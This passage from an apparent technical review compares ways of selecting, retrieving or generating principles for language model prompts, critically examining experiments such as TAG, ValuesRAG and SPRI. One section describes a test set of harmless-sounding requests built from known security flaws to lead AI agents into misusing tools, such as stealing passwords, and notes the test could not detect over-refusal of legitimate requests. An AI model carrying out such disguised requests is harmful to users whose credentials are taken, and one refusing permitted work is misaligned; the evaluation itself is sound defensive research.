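Another experiment varied how much retrieved text the model received. XuanYuan-70B scored 84.7% on the generated law questions without rules, 86.6% with a length limit of 200, 92.9% with 500, 94.2% with 1,000 and 93.4% with 2,000. The average law in the library has a length of 161, so a limit of 200 leaves room for roughly one, assuming both figures use the same unit. The first match alone therefore added only about two points, compared with nearly ten at the best limit, apparently because the right rule was often among the first few results but not at the top, or was too long to fit. ChatGLM3-6B also peaked at 1,000 and lost 1.7 points at 1,500. The researchers attribute such declines to less relevant rules further down the list.

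A search of a library of values may miss the one principle that matters if k, the number of principles retrieved, is small, but a large k fills the prompt with irrelevant principles. The best k for legal questions may also be wrong for personal ones, which often involve two principles in conflict.

*Align on the Fly* compares no rules, retrieved rules and, where possible, oracle rules in its main experiment. It includes neither randomly chosen rules nor a fixed system prompt with general legal or moral guidance, so its gains show that retrieved rules were better than no rules. The lack of a random-rule control matters more for social norms, where any of the 1,000 explanations might have taught the model how the labels work. Random rules would probably have done little for law, because a legal rule has to be about the right subject to help.

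### Matching requests with earlier requests

Requests that fall under the same principle often resemble each other more than they resemble the principle's wording. *Constitutional Experts* (Petridis, Wedin and colleagues, 2024) used this by attaching lists of principles to groups of inputs. In the dementia case, a library might store the honesty principle with earlier requests where it mattered, such as "Should I tell my grandmother that her brother has died?" The new request is much closer in meaning to this question than to "Do not state falsehoods".

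Their system first embeds a set of training examples and divides them into two or three clusters. It then develops a separate list of principles for each cluster:

1. A model classifies a batch of examples using the current list.
2. A second model looks at up to three mistakes, explains each one, and proposes adding, deleting or rewriting a principle.
3. The system tries the changed lists on validation data and keeps the best ones.
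4. It repeats the process for five rounds.

The system compares a new input's embedding with the centre of each cluster, which is the average of the embeddings in that cluster. The answering model then receives the whole list of principles for the cluster with the nearest centre. Petridis and colleagues call each list an "expert" and the arrangement a mixture of experts.

They evaluated the system with PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, on six yes-or-no classification tasks, including hate speech, fake news and sarcasm. The measure was the F1 score,

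F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of flagged items that the model flagged correctly, and R is the share of items it should have flagged that it did flag. On the hate-speech task, one list began with "The comment is hateful" and scored 0.79. Five rounds later, it specified threats against groups and hatred based on protected characteristics such as race, religion or sex, and scored 0.85.

This study isolates the effect of selection because it tests the same way of learning principles with and without choosing among clusters. The average F1 score over the six tasks was 0.733 with one list for all inputs and 0.748 with a list chosen for each input. Petridis and colleagues report this as an improvement of 2.0%, which is statistically significant but small. Their full system beat the best competing prompt-optimisation method by 10.9% on average. The lead was still 8.7% when none of the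 methods used clusters, so most of it came from better principles.

Adding clusters to two competing methods, ProTeGi and PromptBreeder, also helped on average, but not on every task. ProTeGi's score rose from 0.45 to 0.60 at recognising harmful messages in conversations and from 0.63 to 0.74 on sarcasm, but fell slightly on two other tasks. PromptBreeder's score fell from 0.68 to 0.56 on fake news. Each cluster contains fewer training examples than the whole dataset, which may make it harder to learn good instructions.

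The benefit may also have been small because each dataset had a single task and the system chose between at most three lists. On one task, the lists did specialise, with one covering sexually explicit speech and the other sarcasm and insults. A general assistant faces a much wider range of requests, so both right and wrong choices of principles could matter more there. Wrong choices are a risk because an input that falls between two clusters gets only one list. Petridis and colleagues suggest drawing the most relevant principles from several clusters, but did not test this.

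### Retrieving examples of good and bad answers

*Leveraging RAG for Training-Free Alignment of LLMs* (2026) replaces principles with examples. Its method, RAG-Pref, keeps two collections of answers, one that annotators or developers preferred and one that they rejected. For each request, it retrieves the k closest answers from both collections and tells the answering model to follow the preferred answers and avoid the rejected ones.

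For the dementia request, the preferred example reply might suggest looking at photographs of the mother together, and the rejected one might advise repeating the facts until the father accepts them. Using examples helps when the underlying principle is hard to state, because nobody has to put it into words. But the answering model has to infer why the preferred reply was better, as does anyone who later inspects the prompt.

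The main test used requests that sound harmless but would lead an AI agent to misuse its tools, for instance to steal passwords. The researchers generated these requests from a public catalogue of known security flaws. Across five open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, RAG-Pref increased the share of these requests that the models refused about threefold on average. It also did better than ordinary retrieval, which does not contrast good examples with bad ones. Ordinary retrieval made two of the models refuse less often than they did without any retrieval.

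However, the test set contained only attacks, so a model that refused every request would have scored perfectly. The result therefore does not show whether RAG-Pref also makes models refuse legitimate requests. The test attacks came from the same process as those in the collection, which makes close matches more likely than with new kinds of attacks. RAG-Pref also improved on ordinary retrieval on two general conversation benchmarks with LLM judges, but by much less.

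The paper offers a mathematical argument for including rejected answers. Let X be the request, Y the answer, and Z⁺ and Z⁻ the preferred and rejected examples. *Mutual information*, written I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The paper proves that

I(Y; Z⁺, Z⁻ | X) ≥ I(Y; Z⁺ | X)

The inequality follows from the chain rule for information, because the difference between its two sides is I(Y; Z⁻ | X, Z⁺), which cannot be negative. It shows that rejected examples never make the answer less predictable on average, but a predictable answer can still be bad. If the search for the dementia request returned only advice about medication, that advice could also make the answer more predictable by steering it in an unhelpful direction. The evidence that contrasting examples help must therefore come from the experiments.

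### Retrieving the values of similar people

ValuesRAG (Seo et al., 2025) selects values according to who is asking. Its library comes from the World Values Survey, in which 97,221 people around the world answered questions about topics such as religion, trust and politics. For each respondent, a language model writes one paragraph about their values and another about their background, including country, age, education and social class.

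The task is to predict how a given person would answer a survey question. A program compares the embedding of this person's background with those of all respondents and takes the 100 closest. A second model, called a reranker, rescores the 100 for relevance, and the values of the top three go into the prompt. The answering model then judges which of the three people most resemble the given person and infers an answer.

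This search does not use the survey question, so S, in the notation used earlier, depends on the person but not on the question. If a 50-year-old teacher from Ohio asked ValuesRAG about her father's dementia and then about a tax return, it would retrieve the same three profiles both times. ValuesRAG therefore fits values to people, which may suit questions on which cultures differ, but it cannot pick out the principle needed for a particular request.

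Seo and colleagues tested the system on six regional surveys, from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa. They reduced each answer to agreement or disagreement, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table shows average accuracy in percent for two models from 2024.

| Information in the prompt | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 49.7 | 51.1 |
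| Five randomly chosen examples | 51.2 | 51.5 |
| The person's background | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Background and five examples | 57.2 | 56.6 |
| ValuesRAG with three profiles | 62.0 | 59.8 |

The third row is a control, in which the model receives the same description of the person as in ValuesRAG but none of the retrieved values. Retrieval raised the score above this control by 4.3 points for GPT-4o mini and 3.2 for Gemini. The number of profiles made little difference. GPT-4o mini scored 60.8% with one profile, 62.0% with three and 60.7% with ten.

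None of the conditions used profiles of randomly chosen people. *InterviewSim* (2026), which concerns simulating individual personalities from interviews, describes a control of this kind that draws k stored examples at random for each question. Any advantage of retrieval over this control must come from the relevance of the examples, not from having more of them in the prompt. For ValuesRAG, using three random respondents from the same country would be an even stricter comparison. If accuracy were nearly the same as with retrieved profiles, the similarity search would be contributing very little.

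In another experiment, which comes close to an oracle condition, Seo and colleagues gave the model a summary of the target person's own values and asked it to predict that person's answers to 52 questions held back from the summary. GPT-4o mini reached 68.9% with the summary, compared with 67.5% with only the person's background and 61.8% with neither. Gemini scored 0.8 points higher with the summary than with only the background. This experiment used the World Values Survey rather than the regional surveys, so its scores aren't directly comparable with those in the table. Still, if people's own values add so little to a description of their background, a better search for similar people may not improve predictions much. The small gain also makes it harder to attribute the larger gain from other people's values to the quality of the match.

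Predicting an answer is also a different task from giving good advice. If a system retrieves the opinions of people like the teacher, it may repeat what her neighbours would say about lying to a parent, whether or not that would help her or her father.

A follow-up, *Toward Culturally Aligned LLMs through Ontology-Guided Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Seo, Choi and colleagues, 2026), adds a map of how values relate to one another. The system retrieves parts of this map along with profiles of similar people, has several simulated people answer, and uses a judging agent to combine the results. The paper reports improvements over competing methods with four models, but the overall gain doesn't show how much came from better retrieval and how much from the additional agents.

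Searching by request instead of by person has also had mixed results with cultural norms. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used retrieval as a baseline in *NORMCRAFT*. A small 2026 model scored lower on all five of their measures when given the three closest norms than when given none.

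## Choosing principles by checking whether they apply

A rule can apply to a request without resembling it. *Beyond Similarity* (Sun, Xu and Li, 2026) gives an example from Wikipedia's neutrality policy. An editor wants to revise a sentence that calls Hamas a "militant organization". Similarity retrieval finds passages on how to describe political movements, because they share the sentence's subject. The rule that applies tells editors not to assert disputed descriptions in Wikipedia's own voice, whether the subject is a political movement or a film.

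Their alternative splits each rule into a *condition*, which states when the rule applies, and an *action*, which states what to do. The aim is then to find the set

R*(x) = { r ∈ L : cond(r) holds for x }

where x is the request, L the library and cond(r) the condition of rule r. This set may be empty or contain dozens of rules, whereas similarity retrieval returns k principles for every request.

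*When Retrieval Metrics Mislead* (Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) measures how far similarity and applicability can diverge. It uses τ-bench, a benchmark in which models act as customer-service agents under company rules. The benchmark's airline tasks come with 122 written statements, some rules and some facts about a booking. At each decision point, a program ranked the statements by similarity to the customer's request and the evidence so far. The rule that governed the decision ranked first only 7% of the time, and its median rank was about 45.

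Failing to retrieve the governing rule hurt decisions less than one might expect from these figures. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to decide whether the agent's next action should go ahead, needed more evidence or broke the rules. Its average F1 score was 0.604 with the governing rule, 0.580 with the most similar statement, 0.315 with a random one and 0.206 with none. The most similar statement therefore closed 94% of the gap between having no statement and having the governing rule, even though an annotator judged most of the retrieved statements inapplicable. A statement on the same subject may help a model recognise the kind of case. But the test covered only 85 decision points from 15 tasks, and the 95% interval for the difference between the most similar statement and the governing rule runs from −0.23 to +0.21. The model had also seen the right rule in every training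 example, which probably made it worse at deciding without one.

### Six yes-or-no questions

In the dementia example, similarity retrieval with k = 2 returned the principles on medical caution and comfort but missed the one on honesty. The table replaces the similarity scores with a condition for each principle.

| Principle | Condition | Does the request meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | The person is deciding whether to tell someone the truth. | Yes |
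| Comfort in distress | Someone in the request is grieving or frightened. | Yes |
| Medical caution | The person asks what illness someone has or how to treat it. | No |
| Autonomy | Someone's decision about their own life is at stake. | Unclear |
| Plain formatting | The answer will be prose. | Yes |
| Privacy | A good answer would need further personal details. | No |

The check selects honesty, comfort and plain formatting, and drops medical caution even though it shares a topic with the request. Plain formatting applies to almost every request, so a developer could put it in the fixed system prompt and skip checking it each time.

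Only the comfort principle came with a condition. Someone had to write conditions for the other five, and the result depends on how they are worded. The medical caution principle would pass if its condition were "the request mentions an illness". If the condition for honesty were "the answer contains a falsehood", nobody could check it until the answer was written. The person or model that writes the conditions therefore makes much of the judgment about relevance that the search would otherwise make.

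### From a document to rules with conditions

The method in *Beyond Similarity*, Task-Aligned Retrieval (TAG), writes these conditions automatically. It turns a source document into a library in five phases:

1. A language model copies out every passage that requires, forbids, recommends or permits something.
2. It splits passages that contain several instructions, so that each unit has one condition and one action.
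3. It rewrites vague units. For instance, the condition "the text is biased" becomes a test of whether the sentence makes an evaluative claim in the author's voice without attributing it to anyone.
4. It compares rules that share a topic label, merges duplicates and flags conflicts.
5. An ordinary program discards rules whose source text does not appear in the document and looks for passages that no rule covers.

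This happens once, before any requests arrive. For each request, a model called the matcher receives one rule at a time and answers yes or no to whether the rule applies. Sun, Xu and Li avoid putting many rules into one call because they expect the rules to interfere with one another. The matcher sees each rule's condition but not its action, since an action that sounds useful could bias its judgment. The matcher is told to answer no when in doubt.

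Finally, the answering model receives the request and only the actions of the matched rules. In the dementia case, these would be to avoid falsehoods, attend to the feeling first and write short paragraphs. Because the answering model does not see the rules' conditions, it cannot reconsider which rules apply, but it is also less likely to detect a wrong match.

Answering no in doubtful cases suits a rulebook with sharp conditions better than a library of values, because it is often debatable whether a value applies to a case. Autonomy, for example, would be left out of the dementia case, although some people would think it important.

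### Three tests against showing every rule

The researchers compared TAG with three alternatives: no rules, all extracted rules at once, and similarity retrieval of the 5, 10, 15 or 20 closest passages from the source document. They ran three tasks:

- **Neutrality:** The model rewrote 107 sentences that Wikipedia editors had flagged, and an LLM judge decided whether each rewrite fully fixed the problem.
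- **Code style:** The model wrote 164 short Python functions, which the program Pylint scored for style, with 10 as the best score. The rules came from PEP 8, Python's official style guide.
- **Basketball contracts:** The model judged whether 156 sets of proposed player transactions complied with the labour agreement of the National Basketball Association (NBA). If one did not, the model also had to identify the offending transaction and the team responsible.

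DeepSeek-V4 and the smaller Qwen3-30B wrote the answers. The table gives percentages for neutrality and the NBA task, and Pylint scores for code style.

| Guidance in the prompt | Neutrality, DeepSeek | Neutrality, Qwen | Style, DeepSeek | Style, Qwen | NBA, DeepSeek | NBA, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 6.5 | 9.12 | 8.26 | 42.9 | 30.1 |
| 5 closest passages | 55.1 | 57.0 | 9.13 | 8.63 | 40.4 | 32.1 |
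| 10 closest passages | 59.8 | 55.1 | 9.21 | 8.80 | 43.6 | 31.4 |
| 15 closest passages | 59.8 | 58.9 | 9.20 | 8.70 | 34.6 | 29.5 |
| 20 closest passages | 60.8 | 53.3 | 9.11 | 8.85 | 42.9 | 32.7 |
| All rules | 63.5 | 62.6 | 9.32 | 9.23 | 39.7 | 34.0 |
| TAG | 68.2 | 64.5 | 9.36 | 9.27 | 44.2 | 35.9 |

TAG has the best score in every column, but some of its leads are only a few cases. On neutrality with DeepSeek-V4, it fixed 73 of the 107 sentences, compared with 68 for the all-rules prompt, 65 for the best similarity retrieval and 35 without rules. With Qwen, the corresponding numbers were 69, 67, 63 and 7. Having rules made a large difference, and choosing among them instead of using them all fixed five more sentences with DeepSeek-V4 and two more with Qwen.

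Two students also rated rewrites of the first 40 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. They judged that TAG fixed 92% of the problems, compared with 85% for the all-rules prompt and 65% for similarity retrieval of 20 passages. TAG's lead over similarity retrieval was statistically significant, but its lead over the all-rules prompt was not.

The LLM judge's scores for the same 40 sentences raise a further doubt. It credited TAG with 28 fixes and the all-rules prompt with 22, a lead of six. Over all 107 sentences, TAG led by only five fixes with DeepSeek-V4 and two with Qwen. If the students rated the same rewrites as in the main test, TAG did slightly worse than the all-rules prompt on the other 67 sentences, by 45 fixes to 46 with DeepSeek-V4 or 41 to 45 with Qwen.

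The two methods also may not have used the same library. The paper reports 119 neutrality rules when it describes the extraction but lists 131 in the all-rules prompt. If the 12 extra rules, which could be duplicates, were missing from TAG's library, part of the difference between the methods would come from the library and not from selection.

TAG's rewrites with Qwen were less fluent than those from the all-rules prompt, with an average score of 3.79 out of 5 compared with 4.33. TAG's rewrites also preserved slightly less of the original content with both models.

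On code style, TAG beat the all-rules prompt by 0.04 points with both models. The researchers attribute the small gains to code resembling the rules that govern it, which lets similarity retrieval already work well. This does not closely fit the DeepSeek-V4 results, where retrieving passages hardly improved on having no rules. A more likely reason is that scores started near the maximum. The rules also made some of Qwen's programs fail. Qwen passed the functional tests on 153 of the 164 tasks without rules and on 148 with either TAG or all rules.

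On the NBA task, DeepSeek-V4 solved 69 of the 156 problems with TAG, 68 with the best similarity retrieval, 67 without rules and 62 with all rules. Qwen solved 56 with TAG, 53 with all rules and 47 without any. Under the published prompt, the model must call a deal legal unless the material provided shows otherwise. If the researchers kept this instruction in the condition without rules, the model could have judged many legal deals correctly by default.

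*PolicyGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in contract review when it tested models on five non-disclosure agreements. Reviews were better when GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, chose the paragraphs than when embeddings did, but neither method was materially better than putting the whole contract into the prompt.

### Which part of TAG helps

TAG changes both what the library stores and how the selector chooses from it. To separate these effects, the researchers ran all four combinations on the neutrality task with Qwen. The table gives the percentage of problems fixed.

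| Library | Selected by similarity | Selected by applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the policy | 53.3 | 59.8 |
| Rules with conditions | 54.2 | 64.5 |

Checking whether principles applied fixed seven more sentences than similarity retrieval when the library contained passages, and eleven more when it contained rules. Rewriting the passages as rules fixed only one more sentence with similarity retrieval and five more with applicability checks.

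The 11-sentence gain may overstate the value of the checks, because they gave Qwen 33 rules on average, compared with 21 for similarity. More rules seem to have helped on this task, since Qwen fixed 62.6% with the entire list. A fairer comparison would have given Qwen the 33 most similar rules.

In another test, the researchers asked the matcher whether each rule was *relevant* instead of whether its condition held. DeepSeek-V4's fix rate fell from 68.2% to 63.6%, about the same as its rate with all the rules. The researchers conclude that the wording of the question matters more than using a language model as the selector. But this version also gave the matcher each rule's action, so the wording may not account for the whole difference.

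Of the five phases, leaving out phase 3, which makes conditions checkable, did the most harm. Without it, five fewer sentences were fixed on the neutrality task, and Qwen solved about ten fewer NBA problems. The average number of matched NBA rules rose from 14 to 34, because vague conditions seem to hold for almost anything. Leaving out any other phase reduced the number of fixed neutrality sentences by three or four, which is too small a range to rank those phases. This suggests that entries such as "be respectful where appropriate" would be a problem in a library of values, because "where appropriate" gives a matcher almost nothing to test.

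### What one check per rule costs

The instructions, a short request and a rule for each check come to roughly 400 *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process and providers charge for. The table multiplies this by the number of rules in the library. Its assumptions are that each check takes half a second, that 100 checks run at once and that the matcher wrongly accepts 1% of rules that do not apply.

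| Rules in the library | Tokens per request | Waiting time | Wrongly accepted rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40,000 | 0.5 seconds | 1 |
| 1,000 | 400,000 | 5 seconds | 10 |
| 100,000 | 40 million | 8 minutes | 1,000 |

At 1,000 rules, the checks are slow and expensive but possible. At 100,000, they are impractical, and faster or cheaper models would not be enough to fix this. As the last column shows, even a matcher that correctly rejects 99% of inapplicable rules would wrongly select about a thousand of them, alongside the few that apply. OPO's library of almost a million rules would require about ten times as many checks and produce about ten times as many mistakes.

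With a small library, the prompt can include the action of every rule. If each action takes 40 tokens, 100 actions take 4,000 tokens, a tenth of what the checks use. *Beyond Similarity* reports that TAG reduces the retrieved context by up to 93%, but this counts only the text that reaches the answering model. The paper acknowledges that matching requires extra computation and states that the shorter prompt partly offsets it. By this estimate, the offset is small. The checks are therefore worthwhile only if they improve the answers, which depends on how well the answering model handles the full list.

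### Checking only a shortlist

A common remedy is to select in two stages. A lightweight search first produces a shortlist of, say, 50 rules, and the matcher then checks only those. This uses about 20,000 tokens regardless of the library's size and limits the number of wrong matches.

However, the matcher cannot recover a rule that the search left out. If the shortlist contains 80% of the applicable rules and the matcher accepts 90% of those, the answering model receives 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of them. In the dementia example, a shortlist of three would contain medical caution, comfort and autonomy. The matcher would correctly keep comfort and reject the other two, but the search would already have left out honesty. Because the search relies on similarity, it tends to miss the rules for which applicability checks are most useful.

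This loss grows as the library gets larger. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Factual Knowledge*, built RuleWorld, a collection of millions of invented rules such as "if X is happy, then X will go to the forest". They searched it with a combination of embeddings and word matching. A shortlist of 100 contained 76% of the rules needed to answer the questions when the library held 1,000 rules written in plain English, and 59% when it held 10,000. These rules are deliberately abstract and some become relevant only partway through a problem, so a search of real policies may miss fewer.

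Better embeddings do not necessarily improve retrieval. *Policy Central* (2026) describes a system that looks for conflicts between police policies by retrieving similar passages and having a model judge each pair. Its developers tried five changes to the embeddings, including adding titles and using longer vectors, and none improved the search. They attribute the misses to how the system divides and filters documents. Letting the model reason before giving its verdict lowered the share of reported conflicts that were real from 44% to 30%.

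Many two-stage systems use a *cross-encoder* for the second stage, as *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026) does for questions about policy documents. A cross-encoder reads the request and a candidate text together and scores how well they match. In the τ-bench study, Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein used a cross-encoder to score every statement, so no shortlist could leave out the governing rule. The rule still reached the top five in only 18% of airline cases and 57% of retail cases. Reading the two texts together is therefore not enough if the model scores general relevance without testing whether the rule's condition is met.

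The stages can also run in the opposite order. *RIMRULE* (2026), a system that learns rules for tool-using agents, first removes rules for tools that the agent does not have and then ranks the rest by similarity. The first step takes little computation because it mostly compares labels, and it is reliable because an agent either has a tool or does not. Values rarely have such clear labels. If a library filed honesty under "factual questions", a filter that classified the dementia request as "family" would remove honesty. Ding and De la Cruz Weinstein met a similar problem when they tried choosing a section of the rules before searching within it. The chosen section often lacked the governing rule, and the results got worse.

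### Rules that depend on one another

Even with perfect selection, the answering model must still apply the rules correctly. Yu and colleagues gave three models, including GPT-5.1 from 2025, only the rules that each question required (an oracle condition), and average accuracy ranged from 74% to 90%.

In one of their cases, a fox starts with seven "ashen frosts" and enters a "celestial garden". Under the rules, the garden makes the fox starve, a starving fox loses three "forbidden voids", and it loses two ashen frosts for each void lost. The right answer is 7 − 3 × 2 = 1. The model had all the rules in its prompt but used only the one about the starting number, and answered seven.

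A selector like TAG would have another problem with this question, because it checks every rule against the original request. The question mentions the garden but not starvation or lost voids, so the conditions of the later rules are not yet met. Those rules fall outside R*(x) as defined above, so even a flawless matcher would reject them. The same could happen with principles about people. Suppose a library contains the rule "If you advise leaving something unsaid, suggest that the whole family do the same." The dementia request does not meet this condition until the answering model has decided to advise leaving something unsaid.

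Chained rules, where one rule triggers the next, are hard for models even without a selector. With 1,000 plain-English rules in the prompt, GPT-5.5 correctly answered 91% of questions that required several independent rules, but only 47% of those that required chained rules. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 86% and 64%. Both models date from 2026.

One response is to select rules again after each step, but this works only if the search finds the right rules. Yu and colleagues let a small model search a library of 10,000 rules for up to four rounds, and it answered at most 20% of questions correctly. A version they trained to find new rules at each step answered 57% correctly, but it solved at most a quarter of the four-step problems.

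TAG's results on the NBA task fit this pattern. DeepSeek-V4 solved 40 of the 61 single-transaction problems with TAG and 33 without rules. On the 69 problems with two interacting transactions, it solved 25 with TAG and 30 without rules. The problems come from *RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024), in which annotators identified the rules needed for each one. The best model tested in that paper, OpenAI's o1-preview, applied about half of the needed rules on the easiest problems and about 40% on the hardest, with the full rulebook in its prompt. Those results are from 2024, and *Beyond Similarity* has no oracle condition, so it is unclear how many of its more recent errors come from selecting the rules and how many from combining them.

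TAG also doesn't resolve conflicts between principles. Its matcher checks each rule separately and cannot rank those that pass. Even if every check were correct in the dementia case, the answering model would still have to reconcile honesty with comfort by itself.

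## Writing principles for the request instead of retrieving them

A selector can only return principles that are in its library. A model that writes new principles for each request could add what is missing, such as guidance on how to reconcile honesty with comfort in the dementia example. However, these new principles would shape an answer before anyone had discussed or approved them.

### How SPRI works

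Zhan and colleagues presented SPRI in 2025 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. It uses a base model, which writes both the principles and the answer, and a critic model, which scores them. The procedure has five steps:

1. The base model reads the request and drafts a set of principles. Its prompt may include *seeds*, which are sample requests with a suitable principle for each.
2. The critic comments on the draft and scores it from 1 to 5 for how useful it would be in guiding an answer.
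3. If the score is at least 4, the principles are final. If not, the base model revises them in light of the comments and the critic scores them again, for up to four rounds.
4. The base model answers the request with the final principles in its prompt.
5. The critic scores how closely the answer follows the principles, and the base model revises the answer under the same rule as in step 3.

For the dementia request, the first draft might be "Be honest and compassionate." The critic could give this a 2 and comment that it doesn't help when honesty causes grief. The next draft might resemble the principle about responding to the father's longing.

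The critic's instructions do not consistently reward this kind of specificity. In the version that Zhan and colleagues used to produce training data, principles must also apply to a wide range of similar questions to score a 5. A principle written for one father's question about his wife could lose a point for being so specific, even though its specificity makes it useful.

Each stage takes at most nine model calls, one for the first draft and two (a score and a revision) in each of four rounds. The two stages together take between four calls (a draft and a score in each stage) and 18, compared with one for a plain answer. After a fourth low score, the base model revises once more and the loop ends, so the last version is not checked.

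In the emotional support test, SPRI averaged between 4.3 and 6.0 calls per answer, depending on the base model and the seeds. If these figures include the critic's calls, the critic usually accepted the first draft. An average of 4.3 means about one extra round for every seven answers. Most of what SPRI achieved with a model at that average must then come from writing principles rather than refining them.

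### Replies to people in distress

The first test used 30 Reddit posts by people seeking emotional support. The models had to help each person with *cognitive reappraisal*, which means reinterpreting a situation so that it causes less distress. The oracle principles were guidance that clinical psychologists had written for this task in an earlier project. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored how well each reply aligned with this guidance, from 1 to 10. The table shows the average scores for four base models, all released before 2025, and the share of the oracle gap that SPRI closed.

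| Base model | Plain prompt | SPRI with seed | SPRI without seed | Expert texts | Share closed with seed | Share closed without seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.90 | 8.00 | 7.67 | 8.67 | 13% | −30% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 7.77 | 8.17 | 7.77 | 8.53 | 53% | 0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.10 | 7.90 | 7.73 | 8.33 | 65% | 51% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7.53 | 8.03 | 7.60 | 8.17 | 78% | 11% |

For GPT-4o-mini, the calculation is (8.00 − 7.90) / (8.67 − 7.90) = 0.10 / 0.77, or 13%.

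Zhan and colleagues claim that SPRI performs as well as expert-written rules. On alignment, the table doesn't support this for GPT-4o-mini and supports it only partly for the two Llama models. Mixtral comes closest, but its 78% is based on a 0.64-point gap between the expert texts and the plain prompt, and that gap was not statistically significant. The paper also reports no significance test between SPRI and the expert texts.

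The oracle scores above come from a version that used the expert texts in six successive calls. A single-call version scored higher on alignment for all four models, between 8.47 and 8.90. Measured against that version, SPRI closed 10% of the gap for GPT-4o-mini, 39% for Llama-3.1-70B, 58% for Llama-3-8B and 48% for Mixtral.

A larger problem is that most of SPRI's gain depended on the seed, which was one of the expert texts. Without it, GPT-4o-mini scored significantly below the plain prompt, Llama-3.1-70B scored the same, Mixtral gained 0.07 points, and only Llama-3-8B still improved clearly. Zhan and colleagues describe SPRI as robust to the choice of seeds because removing the seed lowered alignment by only about 4% on average, but that drop erased about three-quarters of the average 0.45-point gain that seeded SPRI had made over the plain prompt.

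The seed also gave SPRI an advantage in the scoring, because the judge rewarded agreement with the expert texts and the model saw one of them in the seed. The test therefore cannot show whether higher scores came from better support for the person or from closer imitation of the psychologists' approach. The expert condition had an even greater advantage of this kind.

SPRI did better on empathy, which the judge scored from 1 to 5. Even without a seed, it beat the plain prompt by 0.17 to 0.40 points with all four models. With a seed, it also beat the six-call expert version on three models. The expert texts lowered empathy below the plain prompt's score for Llama-3.1-70B and Mixtral, so they are not an upper limit for this measure.

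In one published example, a model-written principle fits the request better than the expert one. A person describes lasting sadness after the pandemic, with no close friends, no contact with their family, and a therapist who keeps repeating himself. The expert text recommends breaking the problem into a to-do list and turning to friends or family for support. Llama-3.1-70B instead wrote a principle about exploring a new therapist or a support group, which addresses the complaint about the therapist and does not rely on friends or family. However, the person can hardly afford their current therapy, which the principle does not take into account.

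GPT-4o-mini's principles for another request are much less specific. A student with exams on each of the next three days has lost their appetite and has pulled out hair in the shower. The principles recommend separating self-worth from grades, acknowledging anxiety and treating the exams as an opportunity for growth. They don't mention eating or having exams three days in a row, and they would suit almost any anxious student.

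### A collapse caused by irrelevant principles

Zhan and colleagues also tested the effect of giving the model an unsuitable principle. In the "default principles only" condition, the model had to base its reply on one of six "default" principles, drawn at random. These covered subjects such as sex education in American schools, exceptions to abortion bans and how to greet a client from Saudi Arabia. Alignment fell to 2.13 for GPT-4o-mini, 2.80 for Mixtral and just over 6 for the two Llama models.

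The paper takes this result as evidence for context-specific principles. Irrelevant guidance can do great harm, and any selector that returns its closest entry regardless of fit risks this harm. But the result does not show that good fixed principles fail, because a rule about greeting Saudi clients is not a reasonable guide for consoling a student. Repetition made the harm worse. GPT-4o-mini scored 5.67 when it used the irrelevant principle in one call instead of six.

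A fairer comparison would have used the same well-written principle about emotional support for every post. The expert texts come close to this, because the psychologists intended them for a broad range of situations. They wrote one for each of six ways people interpret events, such as how responsible they feel. These reusable texts scored higher on alignment than the principles SPRI generated for each post, although the measure favoured the expert texts.

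### Criteria for judging answers

The second test applied SPRI to evaluation. It used BiGGen Bench, a collection of tasks in which people wrote a separate scoring rubric for each task and rated answers from several models. Zhan and colleagues used 2,780 rated answers to 695 tasks. They gave SPRI three human-written rubrics as seeds for each of the eight abilities in the test, and had it write a new rubric for each task. A model then scored the answers with the new rubrics, and the researchers measured how closely its scores correlated with the human ratings.

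| Judge | Plain question | Fixed general rubric | SPRI without seeds | SPRI with seeds | Human-written rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.377 | 0.416 | 0.410 | 0.472 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.386 | 0.421 | 0.410 | 0.480 | 0.556 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 0.307 | 0.273 | 0.245 | 0.288 | 0.367 |
| Prometheus-2-8x7B | 0.311 | 0.289 | 0.297 | 0.333 | 0.386 |

With seeds, SPRI closed 55% of the gap between the plain question and the human-written rubrics for the first two judges and 29% for Prometheus. Mixtral did worse with SPRI's rubrics than with the plain question. The seeds again made a large difference. Without them, SPRI's rubrics helped three of the four judges less than the fixed general rubric, which only lists qualities such as relevance, accuracy and depth.

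The human-written rubrics had their largest lead on the safety tasks, which are the closest to questions of value. GPT-4o-mini's correlation on these tasks was 0.112 using the plain question, 0.175 using SPRI without seeds, 0.385 using SPRI with seeds, and 0.664 using the human-written rubrics.

A generated rubric can miss a conflict within a task. In one task, the instructions call for a translation into English, but the worked examples translate from French into German. The human rubric addresses this conflict by reserving the top score for an answer that follows the instruction. GPT-4o-mini's rubric requires only an accurate and grammatical English translation and does not mention the conflict.

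Later studies confirm that models have difficulty writing good criteria. In *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), model judges had to choose the better answer in each of 1,147 pairs, either without criteria, with criteria they had written themselves, or with criteria written by people. They chose correctly about 27 percentage points more often with human criteria than with their own. *RubricBench* attributes this gap mainly to unstated requirements. For instance, a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks even if nobody asks for them. The benchmark deliberately kept difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer or better formatted, so the gap is probably smaller for ordinary requests.

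The way models write criteria may explain part of this weakness. In the baseline in *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026), a model outlines a strong answer and its likely failures, then turns these into four to seven questions. If the outline omits rest breaks, the questions probably will too. A model that writes its own principles has the same limitation, because it can only draw on what it already treats as important.

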